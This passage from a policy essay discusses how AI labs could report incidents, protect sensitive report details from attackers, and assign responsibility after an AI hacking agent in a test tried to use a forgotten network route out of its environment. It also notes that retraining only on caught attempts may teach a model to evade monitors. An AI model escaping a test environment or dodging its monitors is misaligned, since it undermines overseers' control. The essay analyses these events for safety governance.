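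A lab may also have to report one event to several bodies. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A single reporting desk could reduce the work. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agencies that need it. A similar desk would be convenient for labs, but it would hold reports of every lab's near-misses in one place.

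### Reports that would help an attacker

A collection of such reports would be very useful to a spy, because it would show which barrier nearly failed at each lab. Wei and Heim write that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but that details of security weaknesses can help attackers. The agent's attempt involves both. Other labs need to know that agents exploit forgotten network routes, but an intruder may be able to use the same route to enter the lab's network.

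The AI Incident Reporting Act would protect sensitive and classified information in reports. It would also let the Department of Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate, and require the department to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror). These recipients may have good reason to know, but sharing the information with them creates more copies to protect.

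RAND's main recommendation for protecting know-how is to limit how much of it any one person or system holds. A reporting system could apply this by splitting each report in two. Information about the attacker, such as the address of the fake login page, would go quickly to every lab. Information about the targeted lab's weak points would stay at that lab, where a few cleared analysts could read it.

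This makes both theft and analysis harder. An analyst who sees only the attackers' methods won't notice that four labs have the same weakness in the same cloud service, which may be the most useful discovery. So at least a small team needs to see both halves, and its security would have to be close to that of the labs. If a government can't provide that, it would be safer to ask for less detail than to collect it and risk having it stolen.

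### When the actor is an AI agent

Discipline is supposed to express blame and to influence what people do next. An agent has no salary or career to lose. The lab can end its run, take away its access, retrain the model or withdraw it, but these are corrective actions, like replacing a faulty lock. Retraining can also backfire if the lab uses only the attempts that its monitors caught, because the model may learn to avoid the monitors instead of giving up the behaviour.

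The lab should therefore save the model version, the instructions and the full record of the run before changing anything. With these it can find out how much the model and the test each contributed. It can rerun the test with the network route closed to see whether the agent looks for another way out, and run other models with the route open to see whether they use it too. Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack worked similarly and suggested that repairing the test alone would not have been enough.

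Someone is still responsible for the open route. The engineer who set up the test may have forgotten to close it, a reviewer may have approved the settings without checking them, and a manager may have set a deadline that left no time for checks. The substitution test from just culture applies here as it does to any human error. If most engineers with the same instructions and deadline would have left the route open, punishing this one achieves little. If she knew it was open and started the test anyway to save time, the lab can discipline her for taking that risk, whether or not the agent used the route.

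The Energy Department's 2024 order partly addresses an objection some people might raise, that this excuses the company by spreading the blame until nobody has any. If the site can't identify an individual, the order makes a manager responsible for the conditions they allowed. At an AI lab, that could be the person who approved running a capable hacking agent without independent confirmation that the test was closed. Naming that person before the test begins would make it harder to shift the blame to a junior engineer afterwards.

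It is less clear who should report if an outside company built the test, as Irregular did for several labs. The lab chose the model, reduced its restrictions and has the best access to its records, while the testing company controlled the network. Each could plausibly blame the other. It would be better to require both to report. The lab can explain what the agent did, and the testing company can warn its other customers about the fault. Two reports mean more paperwork and may conflict, but an investigator could use any conflict to decide where to look.

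CNA notes that if an autonomous AI system allegedly committed a crime, the Justice Department could use existing laws on fraud, securities and computer crime. Prosecutors could charge the developer instead of the system and argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

Such a case would depend heavily on what the company knew, so an engineer's earlier report of the same open route would be evidence against the company. But the company could also look reckless if it ran thousands of hacking tests and kept no record of what went wrong. A legislature could encourage reports by preventing prosecutors from using them against a lab that promptly fixed the fault. Prosecutors would object that they would lose some of their best evidence, and a lab might claim protection for a repair that it had recorded but not made. The protection should therefore depend on proof that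 the repair worked, such as a repeat of the test with the route closed.
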